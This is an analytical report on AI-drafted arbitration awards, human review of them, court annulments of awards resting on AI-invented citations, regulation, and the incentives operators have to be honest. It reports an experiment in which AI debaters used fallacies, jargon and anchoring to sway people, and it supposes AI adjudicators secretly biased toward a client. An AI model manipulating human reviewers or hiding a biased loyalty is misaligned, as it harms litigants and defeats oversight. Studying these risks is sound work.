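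Correcting a colleague's marks is somewhat like reviewing an arbitrator's award. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which answers were correct. The work deserved either 8 or 2. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by about 1.4 points on average with the colleague label and about 1.6 with the AI label. Adjusted for differences between the teachers, the distance from the correct mark was 22% larger with the AI label. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

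The freelancer has reason to worry about that asymmetry. An AI that wrongly rejects her website looks strict, and the teachers seem to have taken strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. But whether the mark was labeled as an AI's or a colleague's mattered less than the wrong mark itself. Even teachers who thought they were reviewing a colleague's mark, and had the answer in front of them, corrected only about half of the three-point error on average.

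The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when doing so took extra work. An arbitrator who can approve an AI's draft with one click, but has to write new reasons to reverse it, has the same incentive to let errors stand.

### Judges who ignore the advice

Judges in real courtrooms have been much less deferential to algorithms. In Dane County, Wisconsin, an algorithm recommends whether to demand cash bail from an arrested person. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly varied whether the judge saw this recommendation in 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases where the judge had not seen it and 76% where the judge had. Seeing it changed few decisions and did not make them more accurate.

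*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the wider research on such risk scores and found that judges often overrule them, with no sign of over-reliance so far. But a judge who overrules an algorithm is not necessarily right. In one study the review cites, only some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm. People can also give good advice too little weight, which is partly why *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average.

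The bail results are a poor guide to AI-drafted awards, however. A judge can easily compare a risk score with her own impression of the defendant, but a draft award is a complete argument, and an arbitrator who rejects it has to write another.

Reviewers seem to do best when they can check an AI's claims quickly. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that assesses whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the file. They tested it with 66 law students, who had up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across requirements than students without it, and about 26% faster. Those with the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

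This is good evidence that highlighting sources helps a reviewer check whether a document contains a payment date. It is weaker evidence that highlighting would help in the website dispute, where the reviewer has to weigh a screenshot against a server log. Highlighting also directs the reviewer to what the AI found, so it won't help him notice a log the AI overlooked.

### The JudgeGPT trial

The largest experiment with generative AI in a court system took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The last two columns show how much more each of the other two groups used the tool than the judges who had no access.

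| Access to JudgeGPT | Training | Judges | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | How to use JudgeGPT and check its answers | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| Yes | General course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| No | General course on technology and law | 182 | – | – |

Training clearly affects the use of JudgeGPT. The trial also found that a district where about a fifth of the judges had JudgeGPT and the targeted training resolved about 1,848 (6.3%) more cases a year than it would have if no judges had them.

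That figure is less certain than the usage figures because it does not come from comparing the three groups. Pakistan's court records count cases by district, not by judge, and the available records end in 2024, before the two smaller groups took their courses. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts that had more early-trained judges with districts that had fewer. The effect is also surprisingly large. If only the judges with the tool sped up, each must have resolved about 30% more cases while opening the assistant once or twice a week.

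The trial does not show whether judges catch an AI's mistakes. Mehmood and colleagues planted no false answers and did not count how many wrong answers the judges accepted. Appeals per resolved case fell slightly, which is mildly reassuring, but a litigant may not notice an error or be able to afford an appeal. It is also too early to know how often higher courts will reverse these decisions.

A GPT model also compared each judge's opinions from before and after the trial and found a slight improvement in quality. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. But judges with JudgeGPT submitted opinions containing more AI-written text, and the model might be biased toward such text.

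In about a fifth of the logged prompts, judges asked the tool to do a substantial part of the judging, for instance by asking what the right decision was. Targeted training led judges to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, on which the tool is more likely to invent an answer, and to use it more for summaries and better wording. Training can therefore reduce the number of errors that judges encounter. To test whether it also helps them recognise the remaining errors, researchers would have to make the tool give wrong answers on purpose and see how judges responded.

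### When the AI argues badly but persuasively

A draft award is written to persuade, and its style may influence a reviewer as much as its evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this in an experiment whose method they registered in advance. Each of 369 online participants read a debate between two AIs about who was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as logical fallacies, jargon, excessive length or anchoring the reader on an early claim. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

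The manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to establish the effect of any single technique. Only 30% of participants could tell which side was manipulating them. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be more likely to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

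The order of speaking made an even larger difference. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. An arbitrator who reads the AI's draft before the parties' files may be influenced in a similar way.

The participants were not judges, and they had only 50 cents at stake. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary AI prose would probably have less influence. On the other hand, the participants also read the opposing side's case, whereas in the AAA-ICDR process the parties never see the draft, so nobody argues against it before the arbitrator reads it.

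### A thousand draft awards

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 awards, of which 5% are wrong. A human reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong ones but also wrongly changes 1% of the sound ones. All three rates are assumptions, since nobody has published real ones for AI awards.

The reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 wrong drafts but introduces errors into about 10 of the 950 correct ones. That leaves about 40 wrong awards, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 4%. All 1,000 awards carry a human signature, and the losing parties in those 40 cases have no way of knowing that the award is wrong.

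The same reviewer becomes less useful as the AI improves.

| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong awards after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 9 | 69 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 25 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 16 |

At these rates, review does more harm than good when fewer than about 2.4% of drafts are wrong. A more careful reviewer might spoil fewer sound drafts, but institutions should measure that before assuming human review improves the result.

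Publishing how often reviewers change a draft isn't enough. The reviewer in the example changes about 3% of drafts. A reviewer who changed 3% at random would report the same figure, but would correct only one or two errors and spoil about 28 sound awards.

### Better ways to use a person

The reviewer could decide the case before seeing the draft. Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI write a ruling after he has made up his mind, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that trained people and an AI are almost always more accurate when they decide independently than when the AI advises the people, because nobody then has to tell good advice from bad.

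Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and an arbitrator 90%, that each case has two possible outcomes, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree in 140 and both be wrong in five. If a second arbitrator, also right 90% of the time, settles the disagreements, 14 of those will end wrongly, for a total of 19 wrong awards instead of the 50 the AI would make alone. The real benefit would be smaller, because hard cases tend to mislead both people and models. An arbitrator would also have to read every file, which uses up much of the saving from automation and makes little sense for a $500 claim.

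Rehearing a random sample of cases in full costs much less. An institution could pick 100 of its 1,000 awards at random and have an arbitrator who has seen neither the draft nor the result decide each case from scratch. If four awards turned out to be wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 1% and 10%. Arbitrators also disagree in close cases, so the institution should rehear some awards made without AI for comparison. Rehearings help parties outside the sample only if the institution acts on what it learns.

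Planted test cases measure the reviewer directly. If an institution slips 50 drafts with known errors into an arbitrator's work and he catches 20, his true catch rate is probably between 26% and 55%. The institution should also plant some difficult but sound drafts, to see whether he introduces errors, and make sure that no test award reaches a real party. The tests should start early, since the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row when the wrong ones began. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise recommends that reviewers' training include cases the system is known to get wrong. An operator that chose its own test cases could make them easy, so it would be better for an outsider to write them.

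The last option is to let the losing party ask for a human decision. The freelancer knows about her server log and has a strong reason to point it out. If the losers of 60% of the wrong awards and 20% of the correct ones ask for a human decision, and the arbitrator is again right 90% of the time, he corrects 27 errors and makes 19 new ones, which leaves 42 wrong awards. That is about as many as with ordinary sign-off, but he has to read only 220 files.

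However, 20 of those 42 mistakes would affect people who never asked for a human decision. They may not have understood the award, or may have assumed that objecting was hopeless. Few of the debtors in Los Angeles respond even to a lawsuit. The right to a human decision therefore needs to be free and easy to use, and the award should explain it. An automated escrow contract would also have to hold the money until the deadline for asking had passed.

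## Can a court undo what an AI adjudicator has decided?

A party who loses before an AI adjudicator and cannot get a second decision from the institution that ran it may still ask a state court to annul the award. Courts annul awards only for a few serious defects, and a wrong answer is normally not one of them. The loser therefore has to show that the AI compromised the procedure, not just the result. Two losing parties in Canada did this in April 2026.

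### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

Centre de Santé Osman, a care provider in Quebec, houses adults on behalf of the public health authority. It signed two agreements with the authority in August 2019 and later claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for a period when it had beds ready but received no payment. The authority refused the claim in 2021, and Osman had 90 days to send a formal notice of disagreement under the national agreement that governs such providers. Its association, ARIHQ, sent one in August 2024, almost three years after the refusal.

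The agreement sent such disputes to an arbitrator whom both sides chose from a list of ten. Michel Jeanniot held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice had come too late. Osman and ARIHQ applied for annulment in early November, just inside the three-month limit.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court first rejected the argument that the 90-day deadline broke a mandatory rule of Quebec law. Judge Martin Sheehan explained that an arbitrator's legal error is not a ground for annulment, even when it concerns a mandatory rule. A court can step in only if the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already accepted a similar notice clause in a construction contract.

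The second argument was about the award's sources. Jeanniot had relied on a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article. The three decisions did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the earlier award did not exist either. Jeanniot cited other cases only when summarising the parties' arguments, so no genuine authority supported his own reasoning.

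Quebec's code lists failure to follow the arbitration procedure, but not the use of AI, as a ground for annulment. Sheehan applied a two-step test to the procedural ground.

1. The court asks whether there was a significant breach of the agreed procedure that calls the integrity of the arbitration into question. A trivial slip that could not have affected the result does not count.
2. If there was, the court weighs how serious the breach was in that arbitration, how far it undermined the process, and how much it affected the award.

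On the first step, Sheehan held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. Writing the reasons is part of the job, because an arbitrator who tries to justify a first impression sometimes discovers that it was wrong. An arbitrator may use research assistants and reliable AI tools, but may not delegate the decision to them. Sheehan inferred from the invented sources that Jeanniot had delegated it and had failed to check the outcome. He did not require expert evidence of AI use, since a civil claimant only has to show that an allegation is more likely true than not.

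On the second step, the invented sources were central to the reasoning, and a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have made Jeanniot reconsider. Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

The inference that Jeanniot delegated the decision is open to doubt. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* quotes his account to a trade publication, in which he said he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, the AI only added authorities to a decision he had already made, and his fault was carelessness. But the annulment would still be defensible, because an arbitrator who looks for supporting authority and finds none should reconsider the decision.

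The result may also have been right. Given the Court of Appeal's earlier ruling, a new arbitrator could well dismiss the claim for the same reason. The annulment protected Osman's right to have the person it had agreed to decide the claim, not a right to a correct decision.

Sheehan added that an award might survive if the arbitrator used AI minimally or on a minor issue. Another court has since reacted similarly to a false citation. Broughton (2026) reports in *Labour Court slams CCMA commissioner for relying on AI hallucination* that in October 2026 the Johannesburg Labour Court set aside a ruling by a commissioner who had relied on a judgment that did not exist. The commissioner worked at the CCMA, South Africa's state body for workplace disputes.

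Invented citations made the Quebec case unusually easy to prove. Schafler, Howie and colleagues (2026), in *Superior Court of Québec*, suspect that nobody would have noticed the use of AI if it had cited real cases. They also point out that the secrecy of an arbitrator's deliberations may prevent the parties from learning which tool he used and what he typed into it. As models invent fewer sources, the losing side will lack its best evidence that an arbitrator delegated to AI, and busy arbitrators will have more reason to trust AI drafts.

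### LaPaglia v. Valve

A similar complaint in the United States failed before any judge considered it. John LaPaglia, a computer game player, accused Valve, which runs the gaming platform Steam, of raising prices by suppressing competition. He put his loss at $3,266.72. An arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other people and rejected all of them in January 2025. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award, partly because he believed Saydah had left the decision to AI.

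His evidence was much weaker than Osman's. According to the filings quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), the award contained statements that nobody had made in the arbitration, such as a remark about horror elements in Roblox, a children's game. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written that paragraph, and ChatGPT suggested an AI. Reynolds's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* adds that the award came 15 days after the final written arguments, over the holidays, and that Saydah had allegedly mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

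ChatGPT's opinion is very weak evidence, since language models cannot reliably recognise AI-written text. The unsupported statements are better evidence, but human arbitrators also add things they believe they know. Valve replied that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned the lawyer who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration for citing cases that AI had invented. It also pointed out that the petition to annul the award attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it.

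On December 9, 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* to annul an arbitration award, for lack of jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act sets out how courts review awards but does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction to do so. The petitioner needs a separate basis, usually a question of federal law or a dispute worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. LaPaglia's original claims involved federal competition law, but the judge could consider only the petition, which did not. The dispute also fell short of $75,000, since his damages would have come to only $9,800.16 even if an arbitrator had tripled them.

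These parties could still go to state court. Valve told the federal judge that a court in Washington State had already confirmed the award in June 2025. The US Supreme Court has since held that a federal court that pauses a lawsuit for arbitration may later confirm or annul the award, according to the College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026* (2026). That would not have helped LaPaglia, who went straight to arbitration. A freelancer who wanted to challenge an award over her $500 website would normally have to go to a state court, where a lawyer could easily cost more than she is owed.

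### Which errors and biases can a court reach?

Once a court has jurisdiction, the Federal Arbitration Act lets it annul an award on four main grounds. The first is that the winner obtained the award by corruption or fraud. The other three are that the arbitrator was corrupt or showed "evident partiality"; committed misconduct, such as refusing to hear material evidence; or exceeded the powers the parties granted or failed to make a definite decision.

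Under the New York Convention, a court cannot annul a foreign award but can refuse to enforce it in its own country. Among other grounds, it may refuse if the arbitration agreement was invalid, a party was unable to present its case, the tribunal decided something the parties never submitted to it, the tribunal or procedure was not what the parties had agreed to, or enforcement would conflict with public policy. It may also refuse if a court in the award's home country has annulled the award.

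If an AI adjudicator wrote an award against the freelancer, these are the grounds she could try.

| What went wrong | Federal Arbitration Act | New York Convention |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misread the contract | Normally none | Normally none |
| The AI never processed her server log | Refusal to hear evidence | Inability to present her case |
| The AI leans towards clients | Evident partiality | Public policy |
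| The arbitrator secretly let an AI decide | Exceeding powers | Procedure or tribunal not as agreed |
| The client paid the operator to change the AI's instructions | Corruption or fraud | Public policy |

Ordinary mistakes are the hardest to correct. Federal courts in the circuit that covers California can overturn an award for a mistake only if the award is "completely irrational" or shows "manifest disregard of the law". David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government. An American court could therefore uphold an award much like the one that Sheehan annulled. In England, a challenger has to show that the irregularity caused substantial injustice, meaning that the tribunal might well have decided differently without it.

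Courts elsewhere could still adopt Quebec's approach. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the ground Sheehan used closely matches one in the New York Convention and another in the UNCITRAL Model Law. Most courts that apply the Convention's version also look for a substantial defect, or for a link between the defect and the outcome.

The freelancer would have a more promising case over the server log than over a misread contract, because she can show that she submitted the log and that the award does not mention it. The client would reply that an award does not have to discuss every document. If the operator kept a record of what the model read, that record could settle whether the model overlooked the log.

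Bias is harder to challenge because the law on partiality developed around people with clients, investments and friends. The standard is disputed even for human arbitrators. Law360's *Justices Asked To Clarify Arbitrator Bias Vacatur Rule* describes a petition asking the US Supreme Court to clarify it, in a case where an arbitrator had not disclosed an earlier censure. A slight bias in a model shows up only across hundreds of cases, but the freelancer has only one dispute and about three months to challenge the decision. She would need the operator's records, and courts are reluctant to order their disclosure when the applicant has little evidence of bias.

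Courts can deal more easily with bias that comes from the operator. If a marketplace hid its financial interest in pleasing a large client, a judge would recognise a familiar conflict of interest. An instruction telling the AI to resolve every doubt in the client's favour would be even better evidence, but a freelancer challenging the decision would first have to find out about it.

### Agreeing to be judged by a machine

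The strongest argument for enforcing a machine-only award is that the parties agreed to it. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act basically requires enforcing arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms. Neither the Act nor the New York Convention expressly requires an arbitrator to be human.

Schmitz nevertheless thinks enforcement is questionable if no person signs off on the award, and she points out that Congress did not have robot arbitrators in mind when it passed the Act in 1925. The Act's safeguards were written for a decision-maker who can have a conflict of interest or misbehave. If a court enforces a machine's decision but cannot apply those safeguards to it, the loser is bound by the award without the protections that justify making arbitration final. France's code of civil procedure goes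 further and, Mayer Brown notes, allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator.

The parties' consent also matters when a human arbitrator signs an award that someone else helped write. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls drafting an award for a South African arbitrator in 1999, while completing his legal training. The losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to him. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that Milo would do substantive work as the arbitrator's assistant, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction.

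By the same logic, a builder who signed up to the AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator could hardly repeat Osman's argument, since he agreed to an AI draft. He would have to show that the human arbitrator had skipped the promised review. Consent therefore makes an AI-assisted award harder to overturn, whether or not it is right. Standard terms that nobody negotiates should at least say plainly that an AI will decide and that a court will probably not correct its mistakes.

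If a court refused to treat a machine's decision as an award, the winner might still be able to sue for breach of contract, because both sides promised to abide by the decision, much as a buyer and seller can promise to accept an independent valuer's price. Suing would be slower than enforcing an award, and the loser could raise the ordinary defences in contract law. The Mexican court order enforcing a Kleros verdict leaves open whether a court would treat a machine's decision as an award, because a human arbitrator had signed the award in that case.

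### New rules in California, the EU and India

A California law signed on September 30, 2026, bars arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The ban was already in the bill that the state Senate passed on January 29. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), it covers every part of an arbitrator's decision-making. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. Like most California laws, this one should take effect the following January 1.

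The bill lost several other clauses as it was amended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes a June version that also barred arbitrators from letting AI replace their own analysis, and from assuming that an AI tool's sources were real if nobody could verify them. The committee thought that the list of prohibitions mostly repeated the ban on delegation, so losing them may make little difference. The June version also made arbitrators responsible for every part of an award, however they used AI. Losing that clause could matter more to a party who wants to hold an arbitrator to account.

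The new section contains no penalty and no statement that a forbidden award is void. A losing party would have to argue that the arbitrator's breach fits an existing ground, such as exceeding his powers.

It is also unclear whether the AAA-ICDR system can operate in California. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) wrote that an early version of the bill would have kept the system out of arbitrations based there. The American Arbitration Association opposed the June version unless legislators amended it. The final wording on delegation is just as broad and makes no exception for parties who consent. The association could argue that its arbitrators delegate nothing, because the parties themselves assign the draft to the AI and a person still makes the decision. But a system that analyses the issues and proposes the damages seems to make at least part of the decision.

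A federal court might also strike down the ban. While the bill was pending, Horton warned that a categorical ban could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which overrides state rules that interfere with the basic features of arbitration. California's law restricts arbitrators who delegate, so it may not cover an escrow evaluator that involves no arbitrator. The state could therefore end up restricting AI that a human supervises but not AI that runs unsupervised.

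The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a specific case. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The category excludes purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, and some narrow or preparatory tasks. An AI that drafts awards would almost certainly be high-risk. An escrow evaluator that judges a website is less certain to qualify, because its operator could say it is checking a delivery, not resolving a dispute.

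The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, meet standards of accuracy, and allow effective human oversight. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can also demand an explanation of the AI's role in it. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that the EU's institutions agreed in 2026 postpone them to December 2, 2027. The duties could give a losing party better evidence, such as a log showing that the AI never opened her file. But the Act does not make a breach a ground for annulment, so she would still have to use that evidence to prove a ground that arbitration law recognizes.

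India's Supreme Court published draft regulations for AI in courts on June 3, 2026. They require AI to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment" and hold only the human decision-maker accountable. A month later, the same court condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on material that AI had invented, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*.

The article, by two lawyers at an Indian firm, argues that arbitration should not copy the draft in full. A court is a single public institution, whereas in arbitration the lawyers, the arbitrator and the administering body may each use AI for different reasons. A rule that only addresses "the Court" would leave unclear who is responsible when an arbitration body's software writes a draft that an arbitrator signs.

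### When escrow pays first

Annulment works best when the losing party still has the money. If an AI evaluator wrongly rejects the freelancer's website under ERC-8183, the $500 goes back to the client at once, and a judgment annulling the verdict would not reverse the transfer. The freelancer would need another order requiring the client to pay, and a way to enforce it.

A contractor whose work the AI evaluator rejects might not need an annulment. If the escrow terms say that the evaluator is an arbitrator, she may have only three months to challenge the decision, on a few narrow grounds. But if they say only that its approval releases the deposit, its rejection may decide only where the deposit goes, and she can sue the client for the price as she could after any unpaid job. In ordinary arbitration, the winner wants a formal award so that a court can enforce it. In escrow, the winner already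 has the money, so calling the decision an award mainly stops the loser from reopening the case.

Either way, she has to find someone to sue. The client may be an anonymous wallet address, a company abroad or an AI agent. Software cannot currently own property or answer a lawsuit in its own name, so she would need to identify the person or company behind it. Courts can be flexible about how a defendant is notified. In 2022, a US federal court let a regulator serve a lawsuit on Ooki DAO, an online group that ran trading software, through its website's chat box and a post in its forum. The group never appeared in court, and in 2023 the court ordered it to pay about $640,000. A freelancer might not be able to afford a case like that, and if she won, she would still have to collect the money.

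A waiting period between the verdict and the payment would let a court act in time, but the right length is hard to choose. In the Quebec case, 257 days passed between the award and its annulment. At 5% interest, holding $500 for that long costs only about $18, but a freelancer who needs the money for rent cannot wait eight months. Delaying every payment that long would hurt far more winners than the number of losers it would protect.

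A two-week hold would be more practical if the contract extended it whenever the loser obtained a court order or showed that she had started a case. The court's filing fee would discourage some losers from stalling. However, a smart contract cannot verify that a court document is genuine, so a person would have to. The hold would also do little for a loser who did not hear about the verdict or could not afford to go to court.

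A judge can act more directly if someone still controls the money. That may be a marketplace that holds the deposits, an administrator who can replace the contract's program, or the issuer of the digital currency, such as Circle, which can freeze USDC at a particular address. In February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis, which ran a cryptocurrency application, to retrieve assets linked to a large theft the year before. Oasis could comply because its administrators still had enough control over the software to move the assets.

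Some contracts have no such administrator. In 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the government could not use sanctions law to block the unchangeable contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the path of cryptocurrency payments. The court held that the contracts were not property because nobody could own or control them. If an escrow were built the same way, a judge might have nobody to order to stop it.

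An operator that can carry out a court's order can also interfere without one. An administrator who can redirect the freelancer's $500 after a judgment could also do so because a valued client complained. A safer contract would let the administrator pause a disputed payment for a limited time, but require a second, independent keyholder to approve any change of recipient. The freelancer would still need a court that she can afford to use and that can reach the operator. If the operator is on another continent, even a simple order to pause the payment may cost more than the website.

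## What keeps an enforcer honest when its users cannot check it?

When a court is too slow or expensive to restrain an operator, users depend on the operator having its own reasons to be honest. Medieval merchants had a similar problem. A trader who cheated a stranger at a fair could leave before anyone noticed, and no state could pursue him to his home. Merchants took their disputes to private judges who had little power to enforce a ruling against someone from a distant place, yet the system lasted a long time. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) uses a mathematical model to explain how it could have worked.

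### Why merchants obeyed judges without police

In the model, two merchants who will never meet again make a deal. If both are honest, each earns 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. Since nobody knows how anyone else has behaved, every merchant cheats.

A judge who keeps records can deter merchants from cheating each other. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If one then cheats, the victim can complain, and the judge orders the cheater to pay compensation. The cheater can refuse, but the refusal goes on his record and nobody will deal honestly with him again. Only merchants who consulted the record beforehand may complain, so each has a reason to pay for the information.

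This system keeps merchants honest if

(1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[*α* − 1, *f*(*C*)]

where

- *Q* is the fee for consulting the record before a deal
- *δ* is the discount factor, meaning what 1 earned in the next period is worth today (it is close to 1 for a merchant who trades often)
- *J* is the compensation the judge orders
- *f*(*J*) is what paying *J* costs the cheater, which may be more than *J* because moving wealth is expensive
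- *α* is what a merchant earns by cheating an honest partner
- *C* is what it costs the victim to complain, and *f*(*C*) is what a judgment of that size would cost the cheater.

The left side is the value today of the honest trade a merchant expects in future, after fees. He will pay a judgment only if it costs him no more than that. The right side is the smallest judgment that costs the cheater at least what he gained by cheating and brings the victim enough to make complaining worthwhile.

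Suppose an honest deal earns $100, cheating earns $300, consulting the record costs $20 and complaining costs $50. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trade is worth $80 × 9 = $720 to the merchant, so any judgment between $200 and $720 is large enough to deter cheating and small enough that he will pay it to keep trading. If he trades so rarely that his discount factor is 0.6, future trade is worth only $120, and no judgment meets both conditions. Upwork and eBay use much the same threat when they suspend the accounts of people who ignore a decision, and it is similarly weak against someone who was about to leave anyway.

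### When honesty pays the judge

Milgrom and colleagues first assume that the judge is honest, then let the judge threaten to falsely report an unpaid judgment against an innocent merchant unless he pays a bribe. They show that the merchant can have good reason to refuse. If he expects that paying once will lead to further demands at every later deal, his future trade becomes worthless to him. In the example, paying even a tiny bribe and then cheating his partner would earn him at most $280 today and nothing later. If he refuses, he loses today's deal but keeps future trade worth $720. He therefore stays away for one period, and the judge gets neither the bribe nor the fee.

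In general, the merchant refuses if *α* − *Q* ≤ *δ*(1 − *Q*)/(1 − *δ*). The judge then gains nothing by making threats, even if the victim has no way to tell other merchants about them. This result depends on the victim knowing that the judge's threat is dishonest, as a merchant who has paid all his debts does.

The model does not solve the problem of a guilty merchant paying the judge to hide an unpaid judgment, which Milgrom and colleagues thought the hardest kind of bribery to prevent. The merchant could earn $280 by cheating a new partner and give the judge a share, while the judge earns at most $40 in fees from both sides of an honest deal. The new partner will find out that he has been cheated, but not that the judge lied, because an honest judge would have given the same clean report about a merchant who had never cheated before.

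A freelancer who loses her $500 website dispute before an AI adjudicator is in the same position as the new partner. She knows she lost, but she can't tell a crooked ruling from an honest mistake.

### What an operator has to lose

The same reasoning applies to an operator's reputation. Suppose an operator earns a profit *π* in each period, and all its users leave for good after a crooked ruling. With a discount factor *δ*, the profits it loses from the next period on are worth *δπ* + *δ*²*π* + *δ*³*π* + …, or *δπ*/(1 − *δ*). If *π* is 100 and *δ* is 0.9, the loss is 900, so a bribe worth less than that would leave the operator worse off.

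Now suppose only human users leave, and they bring in 5% of the profit. The operator loses 45, so a bribe of 60 would be worth taking. This calculation assumes that the AI users do not care how the operator treats humans and bring in as much business as before. It also assumes that everyone finds out about the crooked ruling. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the expected loss is a tenth as large.

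| Who leaves | Loss if the ruling is sure to come out | Expected loss if the chance is one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 900 | 90 |
| Users who bring half the profit | 450 | 45 |
| Human users who bring 5% of the profit | 45 | 4.5 |

These figures are only an illustration. Nobody knows what share of such an operator's profit will come from humans, though at present nearly all of it does, directly or indirectly. Many AI users are agents that trade for owners who can tell them to avoid an operator that cheats people. The 5% should therefore include any business that humans direct, even if an agent carries it out. The danger comes from AI users that act on their own account, or whose owners do not mind if the operator cheats people.

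For now, secrecy is the larger problem. A loyalty that outside tests cannot detect does not hurt an operator's reputation, however many of its users are human. Reputation also matters less to an operator that expects to close soon. At a discount factor of 0.5, an operator loses only 100 if all its users leave.

### A bond

An operator could also post a bond, as some escrow evaluators do, and forfeit it if somebody proves that a ruling was dishonest. The bond's main advantage over reputation is that the operator loses the same amount whether the victim is a human with one small claim or an AI that brings in thousands of cases.

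In the example, the operator stands to gain 60 from a crooked ruling and to lose 45 if it is exposed and the human users leave. If exposure is certain, a bond of 15 removes the profit. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the bond has to be at least 555, because a tenth of 45 + 555 is 60. The harder it is to prove that a ruling was crooked, the larger the bond must be, and the more it costs honest operators to set the money aside.

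One bond also has to cover many disputes. If the operator can sell 100 rulings at 60 each before anyone exposes the first, it collects 6,000 and forfeits its bond of 555. A bond that grew with the amount of money in undecided cases would be safer than a fixed one.

Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in Roman law, under which a slave owner could set up a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with. The owner was liable for the slave's dealings only up to the value of the fund. They suggest a digital version, in which AI agents must have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. This would at least give the freelancer some money to claim. But the Roman fund also protected the owner, and a modern one could let an operator cheat knowing that it would lose only a small deposit.

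Someone must also decide when the operator forfeits the bond. If another AI adjudicator controlled by the same operator makes that decision, the bond adds no protection.

### Competition

An operator with rivals has more to lose from dishonesty because its users can leave. But when enforcement relies on users' reputations, one operator tends to dominate. Milgrom and colleagues use this to help explain how the Champagne fairs in France stayed at the centre of European trade for so long. A merchant who cheated at a smaller fair could still trade at Champagne, so smaller fairs had trouble competing. Similarly, the operator with the most users has the most useful records, even if its rulings are no fairer than its rivals'.

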